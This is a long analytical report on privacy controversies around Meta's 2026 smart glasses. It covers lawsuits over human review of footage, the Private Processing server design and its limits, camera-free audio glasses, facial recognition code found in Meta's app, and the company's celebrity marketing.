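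| Case or report | Plaintiffs | Main claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed 4 March 2026 | Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, for a proposed class | Meta misled buyers about privacy and human review | Pending |
| Filed 11 March 2026 | Peter Canady, for a proposed class | Sending videos to contractors broke federal and state wiretapping laws | Probably part of the consolidated case |
| Amended 31 August 2026 | Buyers, with bystanders added | Meta misled buyers and never sought bystanders' consent | Pending; appears to continue the Bartone and Canu case |
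| Reported 18 September 2026 | More than 70 people | The glasses exposed intimate footage to reviewers | Possibly the amended case |
| Reported 24 September 2026 | A proposed class | Wiretapping and product defects | Possibly the amended case |

The last three rows may well describe one case. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* says dozens of consumers had joined the expanded suit, which would fit a group of more than 70. Fortune called the amended complaint a "new lawsuit", and other outlets could easily have done the same. By October, lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg were writing about a single consolidated suit in Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. A reader who counted headlines would probably overestimate the number of separate cases against Meta.

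None of the plaintiffs had proved their allegations in court when Hong's article appeared on 4 September. Meta said it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them. Much of the dispute is about what Meta told people, since the company acknowledges that it may review what they send to its AI. Meta could therefore lose over its advertising claims even if it handled every clip according to its own terms.

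### Private Processing

At Connect, Meta also announced a technical safeguard called Private Processing, which is designed to run AI on Meta's servers without the company being able to read what users send, according to Meta. The new opt-out, by contrast, requires wearers to trust Meta to respect their choice.

Meta first built Private Processing for WhatsApp, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read. An AI model on a server has to process the text of a message to summarise it, so Meta needed a server that could do this without giving the company access to the text. It presented the first version in April 2025, for summaries of unread messages and for writing suggestions (Meta, 2025). In May 2026 it used the same infrastructure for Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant (PPC Land, 2026). The technical account below comes mainly from Meta's *Private Processing for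 WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised on 20 October 2026, and, for the glasses, from *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

If the question about the old building went through this system, it would travel as follows:

1. The glasses obtain anonymous tokens, which prove that a genuine device is asking without tying the request to an account. They fetch the tokens at random times, which makes it harder to match a token to a later request.
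2. The glasses encrypt the request and send it through a relay that another company runs. The relay company can see the device's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, but it can't read the request. Meta's gateway receives the request without the address.
3. The gateway picks a protected server. Because Meta's systems don't know who is asking, a dishonest employee can't steer one person's requests to a compromised machine.
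4. The glasses check the server's hardware and software, and refuse to connect if the check fails.
5. The server decrypts the picture and the question, runs the AI model and sends back an encrypted answer.

The fifth step takes place inside a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a larger server, and whoever controls that server can normally read its memory. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the rest of the server can't access, so an administrator who copied the server's main memory would get only scrambled data. For WhatsApp, Meta uses AMD processors for this and NVIDIA graphics chips to run the AI models.

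Encryption alone would not be enough, because Meta also writes the software that runs inside the machine. Protected hardware would still run a version that secretly copied every picture to a reviewer. The check in the fourth step is meant to prevent this.

When the machine starts, the AMD processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor uses a secret key unique to the chip to sign a report containing the fingerprint. The user's device checks the signature against AMD's published keys and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of the software Meta has released. For WhatsApp, the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log. The report also includes a fresh random number from the device, so nobody can replay an old report. It covers the encryption key for the connection as well, so only the machine with the approved software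 can read the request.

A fingerprint identifies the software that is running, but someone still has to examine that software to determine whether it is safe. Meta has committed to giving eligible researchers the programs that match the entries in the log, although it may hold some back, typically for up to 90 days, while other companies fix security flaws. If Meta installed a version that leaked pictures, it would have to record that version in the log, where a researcher could find it. This should deter deliberate cheating, but only if qualified people keep checking, because Meta updates the base software for WhatsApp every week and any inspection soon goes out of date.

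### What the system deletes and what it keeps

On WhatsApp, Private Processing keeps nothing once a session ends. The servers have no database of requests, and in a longer conversation the user's phone resends the earlier messages each time. Someone who broke into the system later would find no old messages.

The version for glasses works differently, because Meta wants them to recall earlier conversations and moments. A wearer might ask where they left their keys, and the assistant can answer only if it has kept a record of the morning. According to Pogorelec, the protected machine encrypts these records with a key the wearer provides, and Meta stores the encrypted copy. When the wearer asks about something in the records, their device gives the key to another machine that has passed the same check. Searches also run inside the protected machine, because an ordinary encrypted database could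 reveal patterns in when and how someone uses their records.

This is a reasonable design for a difficult problem, but "private" means less here than on WhatsApp. Meta's servers would hold a record of the wearer's days, which the company could not read as long as the encryption held and the key stayed safe. An attacker who later found a weakness could steal that record. It would also include people who talked to the wearer, who would have no key and no way to delete their part of the conversation.

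### Known limits and outside checks

In its white paper, Meta is fairly open about the hardware's weak points. AMD does not promise protection against certain side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns about a program without reading its memory. In one, called Prime and Probe, the attacker fills part of the processor's fast memory with their own data, lets the protected program run, and then checks which of that data is gone, which gives clues about what the program was doing. Meta says additional controls and careful software can address such attacks.

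A more basic gap is that the NVIDIA graphics chips Meta describes do not encrypt their memory or the links between them. Someone with physical access to the server and the right equipment might be able to read data there. Meta argues that the chips' packaging and the speed of the links make this difficult, and that no suitable equipment for tapping the links is on sale. That may be true today, but it is a weaker assurance than encryption, especially as the system is meant to keep out Meta's own data-centre staff, among others. Newer NVIDIA chips can encrypt the links, and the version of Private Processing for glasses may not have the same gap.

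These attacks need expertise, physical access or both, and the anonymous routing makes it hard to target a particular person. Under ordinary processing, an annotator can see a wearer's picture as part of their routine work. Even with its flaws, Private Processing would be a large improvement for a wearer who mainly worries about reviewers seeing their footage, as happened in Nairobi.

Users would still have to trust some things they can't inspect. Meta keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private. Its own app or glasses software performs the check on the server, so a wearer has to trust that software. Cloudflare maintains the WhatsApp log as a simple list, without the mathematical structure that would let outsiders prove that nobody had rewritten earlier entries. Pogorelec describes the ledger for the glasses as publicly witnessed, which suggests that more than one party will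 watch it.

Meta said in its 2025 announcement that it had worked with others in the security community to audit Private Processing's design and implementation, and that it would publish components and pay researchers who found flaws. That work concerned the WhatsApp system. It can't establish whether the glasses version is safe, because that version adds long-term storage, which creates risks that a system that retains no data does not have.

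### The same question by both routes

The table compares what each party could learn from the question about the old building. The right-hand column describes Meta's design, assuming it works as intended.

| Who | Ordinary request to Meta AI | Request through Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer's devices | Picture, question and answer | Picture, question and answer |
| The relay company | Plays no part | IP address, but not the content |
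| Meta's network and account systems | Who is asking and from which address | That a genuine device is asking, but not whose |
| Meta's AI servers | Picture and question, in a form Meta can read | Picture and question, inside a machine Meta says it can't read |
| Human reviewers | Possibly the picture, after filtering, unless the wearer has opted out | Nothing |
| Meta's storage afterwards | Voice recording and transcript by default, and possibly the picture | Nothing, or a copy that needs the wearer's key |
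| A person in the picture | No information and no choice | No information and no choice |

Wearers cannot yet use Private Processing on Meta's glasses. In *Meta's Smart Glasses PR Cleanup Campaign Is in Full Swing*, a Gizmodo article on Connect, Pero (2026) explains that when Meta announced the feature for its glasses on 23 September, it had neither released it nor decided which functions would use it. The October revision of the white paper still describes the system as used in WhatsApp.

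How much Private Processing addresses the complaint about human review will depend on which functions Meta uses it for. Meta's examples for the glasses are continuous transcription, search that draws on the wearer's context, and long-term recall. Most of these involve recording far more of a person's day than a single question does. If Meta applied Private Processing only to these functions and kept handling everyday questions about a menu or a building the ordinary way, reviewers could still see the kind of material that Sama's workers described.

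Meta also has a reason to limit Private Processing. The company can't train on pictures it can't read, and footage from ordinary life is useful for teaching its AI to understand what people see. But Meta wants wearers to trust Muse with their shopping, health and money, and many may refuse if they think a contractor could be watching. It is hard to tell from outside which consideration will matter more.

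Private Processing would not stop wearers from filming strangers. Bystanders would gain a little privacy because no contractor would see them, but the wearer would still have the video and could post it. Private Processing could also make some misuse harder for Meta to detect. In the WhatsApp system, AI models can classify what users send, but Meta designed it so that the company can't see the results. If the glasses work the same way, a wearer who used the assistant to harass someone would have the same privacy from Meta as any other wearer.

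## Glasses without a camera

Meta's simplest response to complaints about the camera was to sell glasses without one, the Ray-Ban Meta Audio. Wearers can't use them to photograph strangers, and the glasses produce no pictures for contractors to look at. But they still have microphones and an assistant that sends what it picks up to Meta.

### What the audio glasses do

The glasses play music and podcasts through open-ear speakers, so wearers can still hear their surroundings. Wearers can also make calls and talk to Muse. Meta compares the glasses to advanced earbuds such as Apple's AirPods, according to TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026). TechRadar's *Perv glasses no more?* also lists Dolby Atmos, a surround-sound format. Muse doesn't need a camera for much of what Meta plans for it on its glasses, such as booking appointments or ordering from Walmart by voice.

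Leaving out the camera saves weight and power. The audio glasses weigh 43 grams, compared with 51.5 to 53.8 grams for the camera models, according to the Meta figures that Gangwar cites. The battery lasts up to 12 hours, three hours longer than in the newest Ray-Ban camera glasses, though constant listening would probably drain it sooner. The older second-generation camera glasses last up to eight hours, but only five with continuous audio or calls, according to Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2)*.

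Without a camera, the glasses also can't send Meta AI images of what the wearer is looking at. LensCrafters, an eyewear chain, advertises the camera models to shoppers who want to look at a product and ask Meta AI about it. With the audio glasses, a shopper would have to read the label aloud. That is a small nuisance for most people, but a blind person who relies on smart glasses to describe their surroundings would lose the main reason to own a pair.

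Many other owners may not miss the camera much. The analyst at Techsponential, a research firm that published the report *Meta Connect 2026*, mostly uses a pair of Meta's camera glasses for podcasts. The analyst also makes calls with them because a microphone in the nosepiece sits close to the mouth.

### Which complaints the missing camera answers

Audio glasses have no camera, so they can't covertly photograph or film people nearby. Meta also can't train AI on images from the glasses, and reviewers can't see footage from the wearer's bathroom. This protection is stronger than the opt-out and Private Processing because it doesn't depend on a setting or on trusting Meta's servers, and no software update can add a camera later.

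Removing the camera helps only if people choose the audio glasses. Four days before the launch, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's CTO blames bad actors. Luna removes the camera* that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said a small number of bad actors were shaping the debate about the glasses. If Bosworth is right, the audio glasses do little about the people causing the harm. A man who wants to film women for Instagram will buy a pair with a camera, and Meta still sells dozens of versions.

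The News International's *Meta's new Ray-Ban glasses put privacy first by ditching cameras* (2026) describes the intended buyers as people uneasy about wearable cameras. Such people were already unlikely to film strangers secretly. They may still benefit, because they can wear the glasses at work or at a friend's house without making others worry about being filmed, and they can't record an intimate scene by accident.

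The audio glasses have no camera but can still record sound, and they give bystanders no clear signal when they do, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### When the microphones listen

Before the launch, Tech Times UK reported that the camera-free model would have six microphones. The new Ray-Ban camera glasses also have six, so Meta may have removed the camera without removing any microphones.

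The glasses have several microphones, and a voice reaches each one at a slightly different time and volume. Software can use those differences to favour the wearer's voice over other sounds. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Zuckerberg credits the microphone in the nose pad for the clarity of calls on Meta's glasses, and says he has taken business calls on a jet ski without the other person noticing. This filtering gives bystanders some protection, because it makes their voices fainter in a call. But software can also use microphones to pick up other people. Meta's hearing enhancement feature, for example, has to amplify whoever the wearer is listening to.

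Muse starts listening only when the wearer says "Hey Meta" or presses a button, according to TechSpot. The microphones must already be on to detect the phrase. Voice assistants normally check for a wake phrase on the device and send nothing until they detect it, but they sometimes mistake other words for it and start recording.

Suppose a wearer in a pharmacy queue says, "Hey Meta, remind me to call my sister", while the customer in front is explaining a prescription. The glasses record the request and may also catch some of the customer's words. The audio goes to Meta, and Muse sets the reminder. If Meta's usual rules for voice recordings cover the audio glasses, which seems likely, the company could keep the customer's words for up to a year. The wearer can delete the recording, but the customer doesn't know it exists.

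The opt-out that Meta announced at Connect lets owners of the camera glasses stop the company from training on their visual data, but owners of the audio glasses apparently have no equivalent choice about their voices. People may also help handle some requests. TechSpot has reported that when Muse phones a business for a user, a human sometimes does the talking, and that person presumably has to know what the user wants.

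Jitesh Ubrani, the IDC analyst, told Reuters that Meta needed to find a way to warn people even when a device records only audio. The camera glasses don't give that warning either, because their light signals only photos and video. A warning matters more for a long recording of a meeting or private conversation than for a short voice command, which people nearby can usually hear.

The complaint about audio recording is weaker than the one about filming. Anyone can already record a conversation with a phone in a pocket, and AirPods have microphones but no recording light. The men who post pickup videos would also have little use for sound alone. But people often take out earbuds to talk to someone and leave their glasses on. At a doctor's appointment, the words may also be more sensitive than the picture.

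### US law on recording conversations

In the United States, secretly recording speech can be illegal in places where filming is allowed. Federal law lets people record a conversation they are part of without telling the others, unless they do it to commit a crime or another wrongful act. Most states, including New York and Texas, have a similar "one-party consent" rule. Around a dozen, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree. Oregon requires only one person's consent to record a phone call, but someone recording a face-to-face conversation there usually has to tell everyone taking part. A wearer who secretly records a private conversation between other people can break the law even in a one-party state, because nobody in the conversation has agreed. Most of these laws cover only conversations that people can reasonably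 expect to be private, so a loud argument on a bus may not be covered. It is less clear how they apply when an assistant picks up a few words in the background, as in the pharmacy.

### The Muse Charm

The Muse Charm, which Meta planned to ship in December, raises similar questions about sound. Zuckerberg said it would put the full real-time voice version of Muse on a keychain, so the device must have at least one microphone. Reuters describes its touchscreen and 5G connection but doesn't mention a camera, which suggests that it has none.

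| | Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Muse Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 12 megapixels | None mentioned by Reuters |
| Microphones | Six, according to a report before the launch | Six | At least one |
| Warning to bystanders | No clear signal for sound | A light for photos and video | Unclear |
| Connection | Through a phone | Through a phone | Its own 5G |

People can see a gadget in someone's hand more easily than microphones in a pair of glasses, and they are used to others talking into phones. But if the Charm is attached to a bag or a set of keys, it could sit on a table through a whole conversation without anyone paying attention to it. That would matter less if it listens only when its owner starts a conversation with Muse.

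### Zuckerberg's answer to Joanna Stern

After Connect, the technology journalist Joanna Stern asked Zuckerberg whether the audio glasses were a response to people who disliked cameras on other people's faces or didn't want one on their own. Zuckerberg said no, according to *因被骂“变态眼镜”才推无摄像头版？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Business Insider's report on the interview. He said such a product takes years to develop, so Meta could not have designed it in two months in response to questions raised a few months earlier. He called it a long-planned project but doesn't seem to have given a starting date.

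This is convincing for the summer of 2026. The backlash grew sharply after the Kylie Jenner edition came out in June, and Meta could hardly have designed, tested and manufactured new glasses between then and September. Techsponential's analyst also thinks Meta began work well before the backlash, probably aiming only for a lighter and cheaper pair.

But people had worried about secret filming long before June, ever since the first glasses came out in 2021, and 凤凰网 finds it hard to believe that those concerns played no part in the decision. Zuckerberg's answer also goes further than Meta's statement to Reuters, which said that privacy was not the only reason for the design and so implied that it was one.

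A long development time also doesn't explain the timing of the release, which Pero calls conspicuous. But TechSpot notes that the keynote did not emphasize the missing camera. This fits Zuckerberg's claim that the glasses were not a reply to critics. It would also make sense if they were, because most of the glasses Meta sells have cameras, so it has little reason to advertise the lack of one as a benefit.

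### Telling the two kinds apart

Bystanders will probably find it hard to tell the audio glasses from the camera glasses. Both look like ordinary Ray-Bans, and most people in HateAid's survey couldn't confidently distinguish smart glasses from ordinary ones. The audio glasses come in two styles, the Clubmaster and the squarer Burbank, but few people will learn which styles have cameras. The surest way to tell is to look for a camera lens on the front of the frame, which means getting close to the wearer.

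Someone who recognises a pair of Meta glasses should therefore still assume that it has a camera. That guess will usually be right, because only two styles are audio glasses in a range that Meta expected to pass 100 styles by the end of 2026. However, the number of styles doesn't show how many pairs of each people wear. Owners of audio glasses may face suspicion over a camera they don't have. A pub or gym that wants to ban camera glasses may find it easier to ban both kinds than to have staff check which kind each person is wearing.

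The confusion could also help people who film secretly. Once the public knows that Meta sells glasses without a camera, a man wearing a pair with one can say that his glasses only play music, and the woman he is talking to has no quick way to check. A visible mark on the camera models, like the coloured cameras that HateAid proposed, would help. A mark on the audio glasses alone would be less useful, because people who had never heard of it wouldn't notice when it was missing.

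### Reviews since October

Early reviews were mostly favourable. Bell (2026) called normal-looking glasses with solid sound and much better battery life "a win for everyone" in *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review*, published on 13 October, the day shipping began. Amanda Caswell, in Tom's Guide's *I've been testing Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses for 72 hours*, published the same day, was not particularly impressed at first. After three days, she concluded that dropping the camera was the right decision and that the glasses' lack of excitement might be why she liked them.

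The main reservation about the glasses was their price. Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta Audio hands-on*, published on launch day, called them "Lighter, better looking but expensive". They also compete with earbuds, which many potential buyers already own.

These reviews suggest that the audio glasses are good for someone who wants headphones in their spectacles. It is too early to tell how many people will choose them over a pair with a camera, because Meta does not appear to have published separate sales figures for them. If most buyers would otherwise have bought earbuds, the number of cameras on the street will stay about the same.

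## Facial recognition and glasses that record continuously

Most of Meta's glasses still have a camera, and in 2026 journalists reported that the company was exploring two new uses for it: identifying people by their faces and recording the wearer's surroundings all day. Meta had not launched either, so the evidence comes from leaks, code and executives' careful statements.

### How glasses could identify a face

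In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found code for a facial recognition feature in the phone app that runs Meta's glasses. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) describes the main parts. If a wearer at a party looked at another guest, the feature would work roughly like this:

1. The camera takes a picture, which goes to the app.
2. One AI model finds the guest's face, and a second crops the picture around it.
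3. A third model turns the face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that serves as a template.
4. The app compares this faceprint with others stored on the phone.
5. If one is close enough, the app alerts the wearer that it has recognised someone.

Each faceprint consists of 2,048 numbers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that examined the app. Two pictures of the same person rarely produce the same numbers, because the light, angle and expression change. Face recognition software therefore measures the distance between two faceprints and accepts a match if it is below a set limit. If the limit is too high, the glasses will give strangers the wrong names, and if it is too low, they will fail to recognize people the wearer knows.

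False matches also become more likely as the number of stored faces grows. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. With N stored faces, the chance that a stranger triggers at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. For 500 contacts, that chance is about 0.05%, so a wearer who passes 1,000 strangers a day would get a wrong name roughly every other day. For a million stored faces, the chance is about 63% for each stranger. This makes naming any stranger much harder than naming a friend.

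### Contacts and strangers

PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers considered two versions of the feature. One would recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other would not be limited to those connections.

With the first version, a wearer could get a colleague's name if they had forgotten it, but would learn nothing about a stranger. A tool that identified strangers would be far more useful to the pickup artists on Instagram, who currently have to ask women for their handles. Privacy advocates warned that stalkers and abusers could use it too.

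The contacts-only version is less dangerous, but it would still affect strangers, because the software has to scan a face to determine whether it belongs to a contact. EFF expected Meta's feature to convert every new face in view into numbers. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Facial Recognition Plans for Smart Glasses Are Worse Than We Thought* reports that the app would also have cropped the faces it didn't recognise and saved them in a folder marked "pending". Contacts could be at risk too, since someone hiding from a former partner may still be connected to that person on Facebook.

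Two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with facial recognition in 2024, and Biometric Update notes that companies such as PimEyes have made face search widely accessible. A determined wearer therefore doesn't need Meta's help to identify strangers. A built-in feature would still make a large difference, because most owners would never put such a system together themselves.

### What the internal documents describe

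The New York Times, citing people involved in the plans and internal documents, reported on 13 February 2026 that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its glasses, possibly that year, under the internal name Name Tag. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from competitors and make their AI assistant more useful, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). Discussions about releasing it had begun in early 2025. Meta considered introducing it at a conference for blind people before offering it more widely, but did not go ahead, according to Wareable's *Meta internally testing 'Name Tag' facial recognition for smart glasses*.

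One memo was particularly damaging to Meta. It proposed launching the feature "during a dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. This is good evidence that someone at Meta expected serious opposition and planned around it, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg approved the timing.

Meta had reason to expect trouble over facial recognition because it had been sued over it before. Facebook introduced a feature in 2011 that suggested whom to tag in photos, and shut the feature down in 2021. The company paid $650 million to settle a class action over the feature and $1.4 billion to settle a case brought by Texas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*.

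On the day of the New York Times report, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) urged US federal and state enforcers to block Meta's facial recognition plan. Digital Trends' *Meta is building face recognition into your glasses* reports that more than 70 organisations, including domestic violence groups, later asked Zuckerberg to drop it.

### The code in Meta's app

WIRED's report of 4 June provided evidence that outsiders could check. The app was on more than 50 million phones, and Meta had added much of the code to it as early as January. Cooper Quintin, an EFF researcher who reviewed the code for WIRED, called it "nearly ready to go".

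EFF confirmed the finding through static analysis, examining the program without running it. Another researcher connected a phone to a computer and added a face to the app's database by hand. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view. This is probably the strongest evidence that the feature worked on glasses people already owned, but it doesn't show that Meta used the feature to identify members of the public.

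Some of the coverage made the code sound more advanced than it was. EFF wrote that Meta had deployed it to millions of "always-on surveillance glasses", but the code was in the phone app, and the glasses' cameras don't run all the time. EFF also called the code active, while Gizmodo called it dormant. Both descriptions are defensible, since a researcher could make it run but an ordinary owner couldn't switch it on.

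Meta removed nearly all of the code on 5 June, the day after WIRED's report. A few fragments remained, including an unused link meant to open a recognised person's profile. According to The Next Web's headline, Meta denied that the timing was related, but the article contains no such denial. It reports that Meta did not answer when WIRED asked why it had removed the code and whether it had already planned to. In a follow-up, EFF warned that the deletion did not mean Meta had changed its mind for good.

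### Meta's statements

The company's statements are easier to judge beside what the code showed.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's statement | The code at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April | Meta would be "thoughtful" before releasing anything | Some was already in the app |
| Early June | Andy Stone, head of communications: "the feature does not exist" | The app held three AI models for it |
| Early June | Spokesperson Ryan Daniels: nothing had shipped to consumers, and Meta was not building a central face database | It was on customers' phones, but they could not use it |
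| 8 June | Stone: the feature was "purely exploratory" | Meta had removed most of it three days earlier |

Stone's first statement is true only in the sense that no customer could use the feature. Daniels made a more accurate statement, but used "shipped" in a way many phone owners would not.

The promise about a central database may also protect people less than it appears to. Gizmodo points out that the code seemed to pull information from Meta's servers and store it on the phone. Meta could keep the faceprints only on phones and still draw on the huge collection of named photos people have posted to Facebook and Instagram. Meta declined to answer when WIRED asked before publication whether it had already created the face profiles and whether data about unrecognised people would ever reach its servers.

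In a July interview, Bosworth, the chief technology officer, made a better case for the feature. He said the most common request from blind people was to know who was in the room, meaning people they already knew. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for help remembering whom they were talking to. A contacts-only version could provide most of these benefits, but it would still scan the faces of strangers in the room. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports the interview under a headline that suggests a finished product, but Bosworth confirmed only that Meta was exploring the idea.

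As far as public reporting shows, Meta had not released facial recognition for its glasses by early December 2026.

### The super-sensing prototypes

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds. The wearer could later ask an AI assistant about anything they had seen or heard that day. At one photo every five seconds, the glasses would take 8,640 photos over a 12-hour day.

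In one proposed design, Meta would not store the raw footage and audio, and the wearer could not access them. The system would instead extract metadata about what the recordings contain and upload it for the AI to search, according to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026). Meta was also discussing whether to train its AI models on data from the glasses.

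This design would stop wearers from posting the footage and contractors from watching it, because wearers would never receive it and Meta wouldn't keep it. But metadata can be just as revealing as a recording. If a friend mentions a cancer diagnosis over lunch, a note that she is ill reveals the important part and is easier to search than an hour of audio. It is unclear how detailed Meta's metadata would be.

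The most controversial part was the recording light. Executives had discussed leaving it off while the glasses were super-sensing, although the plans could still change. Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta’s smart glasses privacy update yesterday* gives the reason as "LED fatigue". People would soon ignore a light that was on all day and might then miss it when someone was filming them. That is a reason to use a different signal rather than none, because without one bystanders would have no way to know that the glasses were photographing them.

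In 2025 The Information reported that Meta had discussed using super-sensing to scan bystanders' faces and identify them by name, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on facial recognition for its AI glasses*. The wearer would have to opt in, but bystanders would have no choice. Meta would have a reason to combine facial recognition with continuous recording, because an assistant that remembers the wearer's whole day would be more useful if it could identify the people in it.

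Meta spokesperson Dina El-Kassaby told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company does not comment on internal prototypes. She pointed instead to the Aria research glasses, which Meta had shown at an earlier Connect. She said they use technology that helps people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work", and that wearers and those around them needed to love the glasses.

This reply neither confirms nor denies the Financial Times account. The Aria glasses have cameras, microphones and location sensors, so El-Kassaby's point must be about how they process what they capture. That is consistent with a system that extracts information and discards the pictures. The reply doesn't address whether bystanders would be warned. Meta says on a page about its product testing that a light comes on when testers use the cameras on prototype glasses, but the executives may have been discussing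 a future product rather than current tests.

### Trust in glasses already on sale

The Financial Times story appeared in the same week as Meta's update against tampering with the recording light. The Tom's Guide writer praised the update, then withdrew the praise a day later. Mark McCreary, the lawyer who welcomed the safeguard, said a cynic might see it as a distraction, "Don't look at the fire. Look over here." He had no evidence that Meta had timed the update for that purpose. Still, because Meta shuts off the camera when a customer disables the light, it will find it harder to explain why its own software should be allowed to operate without one.

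Meta's defenders can fairly object that critics are judging devices that do not exist. Companies test many ideas they never sell, and Meta dropped its plan for the conference for blind people. Name Tag and super-sensing are not evidence of how ordinary Ray-Bans affected bystanders in 2026.

The objection is much weaker for the glasses owners might be wearing next year. The facial recognition code worked with existing glasses, and the Financial Times report suggested Meta could add super-sensing to current models through a software update. TechRadar's *Meta’s super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* cites earlier leaks that current models already had the necessary hardware. Their batteries probably couldn't support it all day, but even an hour of unmarked recording would matter to the people nearby.

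Critics would also have less influence if they waited for a launch. Meta removed the Name Tag code a day after WIRED exposed it. The company never gave a reason, but the publicity is the most likely one. A feature is much harder to remove once millions of owners rely on it, including some blind people who may need it.

### What Meta said at Connect

Meta does not appear to have announced facial recognition or super-sensing at Connect. Five days after the keynote, Pero still described facial recognition as something Meta reportedly planned.

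Zuckerberg has described a future that would need something close to super-sensing. In *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview* (Stern, 2026), he imagines wearers with a personal AI agent that sees what they see, hears what they hear, and speaks to them privately. Meta's plan to use Private Processing to recall earlier moments also points toward super-sensing, because an assistant can only recall moments the glasses have captured. Meta seems to have left open whether a light would be on while the glasses captured them.

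## Celebrity partners and Gizmodo's case that Connect was a public-relations campaign

On 28 September 2026, five days after the keynote, James Pero of Gizmodo wrote that Meta was "finally feeling the heat" over its glasses and that much of what it had announced at Connect was meant to reassure people about them.

### Pero's argument

According to Pero, Meta wanted to show at Connect 2025 that it was a force in smart glasses. A year later nobody doubted that, and Pero thought Meta was now trying to convince people that it was the company they should choose. By then the singer Lorde had attacked smart glasses on stage, venues had banned them, and politicians in the United States and Europe had taken up the issue.

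Pero's main evidence is the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, Meta's first pair without a camera. Meta released it just when criticism of the cameras was loudest, and Pero calls the timing "pointed". Pero treats the pair as a privacy measure.

Pero calls Private Processing, which is meant to stop Meta from reading what wearers send to its AI, an olive branch to owners. Pero accepts that it does nothing for people who encounter the glasses on the street, but thinks it shows an attention to privacy that Meta had not shown before.

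The last piece of evidence is Meta's choice of celebrity partners. Kylie Jenner, the reality television star and businesswoman, had promoted the glasses since June, and Meta added Lisa, of the K-pop group Blackpink, at Connect. Pero notes that companies have always used celebrities to sell things, but finds it more interesting that both partners are women, because women have suffered much of the misuse of the glasses. Pero suggests that showing women who accept the glasses could be a subtle way to weaken their "pervert" image.

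Pero is careful in that sentence, but less so elsewhere. The caption under a photograph of Jenner states as fact that Meta is using celebrities to neutralise public opinion, and the line under the headline reads "This year's Meta Connect was all about public perception." Pero infers Meta's intentions from what it did in public and cites no internal document or source inside the company, but someone who read only those lines would think Pero had uncovered a plan. Pero also writes that Meta would never openly admit what the camera-free glasses are for. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a denial from Meta would also fit it.

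### The Jenner and Lisa glasses

Jenner's pair came out in June 2026 with the first glasses to carry only Meta's name. Meta calls them Meta Glasses by Kylie, though some labels read "Starfire", as Engadget's *Meta Glasses hands-on* notes. They have a slim oval frame, a small gem in the corner of one lens and a charging case with a mirror inside. At $399 they cost $100 more than the two plainer styles in the line.

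Meta advertised Jenner's voice, which owners can choose for the AI assistant, more heavily than any other feature, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta’s $399 Kylie Jenner glasses will talk back in her voice*. One of its slogans for the pair, on its page for the whole range, is "You ask. Kylie answers." In *Meta launches cheaper smart glasses without Ray-Ban*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Song (2026) describes asking the assistant at a press event to recommend a cute purple keychain charm. In Jenner's voice, the assistant suggested a bunch of grapes or a lavender doughnut and recommended looking on Etsy or Instagram.

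The main advertisement follows Jenner through a day, filmed from her point of view. She makes half a glass of green smoothie, talks to the man cleaning her pool and lets an employee of a skincare brand put cream on her hand, according to 404 Media's *I Have Thoughts About That Kylie Jenner Meta Glasses Ad*. The people on screen are mostly those who work for her or bring her things. Meta also advertised its glasses as "the only piece in your closet that talks back", a line quoted in Marie Claire UK's *The Internet Is Furious Over Meta’s AI Glasses but Sales Are Booming* (Hammond, 2026).

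This is fashion advertising and has little to do with privacy. Meta's announcement of the line has one bullet point on privacy features and no advice on where to take the glasses off or when to ask permission to film.

Meta repeated the formula with Lisa at Connect. Astro Awani's *Meta lancar Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3, edisi khas Lisa BLACKPINK* (2026), a report from a Malaysian news channel, describes Lisa editions of two frames, the Meta Adventurer and the Capri. Both have star decorations and come with accessories based on Lisa's pets. Techsponential analyst Avi Greengart writes in *Meta Connect 2026* that buyers get a plush case and a charm in a mystery box. The rarest charm is a dog in a veterinary cone, and Greengart expects collectors to push up resale prices.

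Lisa (Lalisa Manobal) is a Thai rapper, singer and actor. In *It's LISA's World, We're Just Living in It*, an interview for W Magazine, Wallner (2026) calls her the most-followed K-pop artist in the world, with 105 million followers, and mentions her deals with several luxury brands. The stars on the glasses probably come from her 2025 solo album, for which she used a five-pointed star to represent five sides of her personality. W published the interview, with its own fashion shoot, about 90 minutes after the keynote began, so the magazine must have prepared it before the public knew about the partnership.

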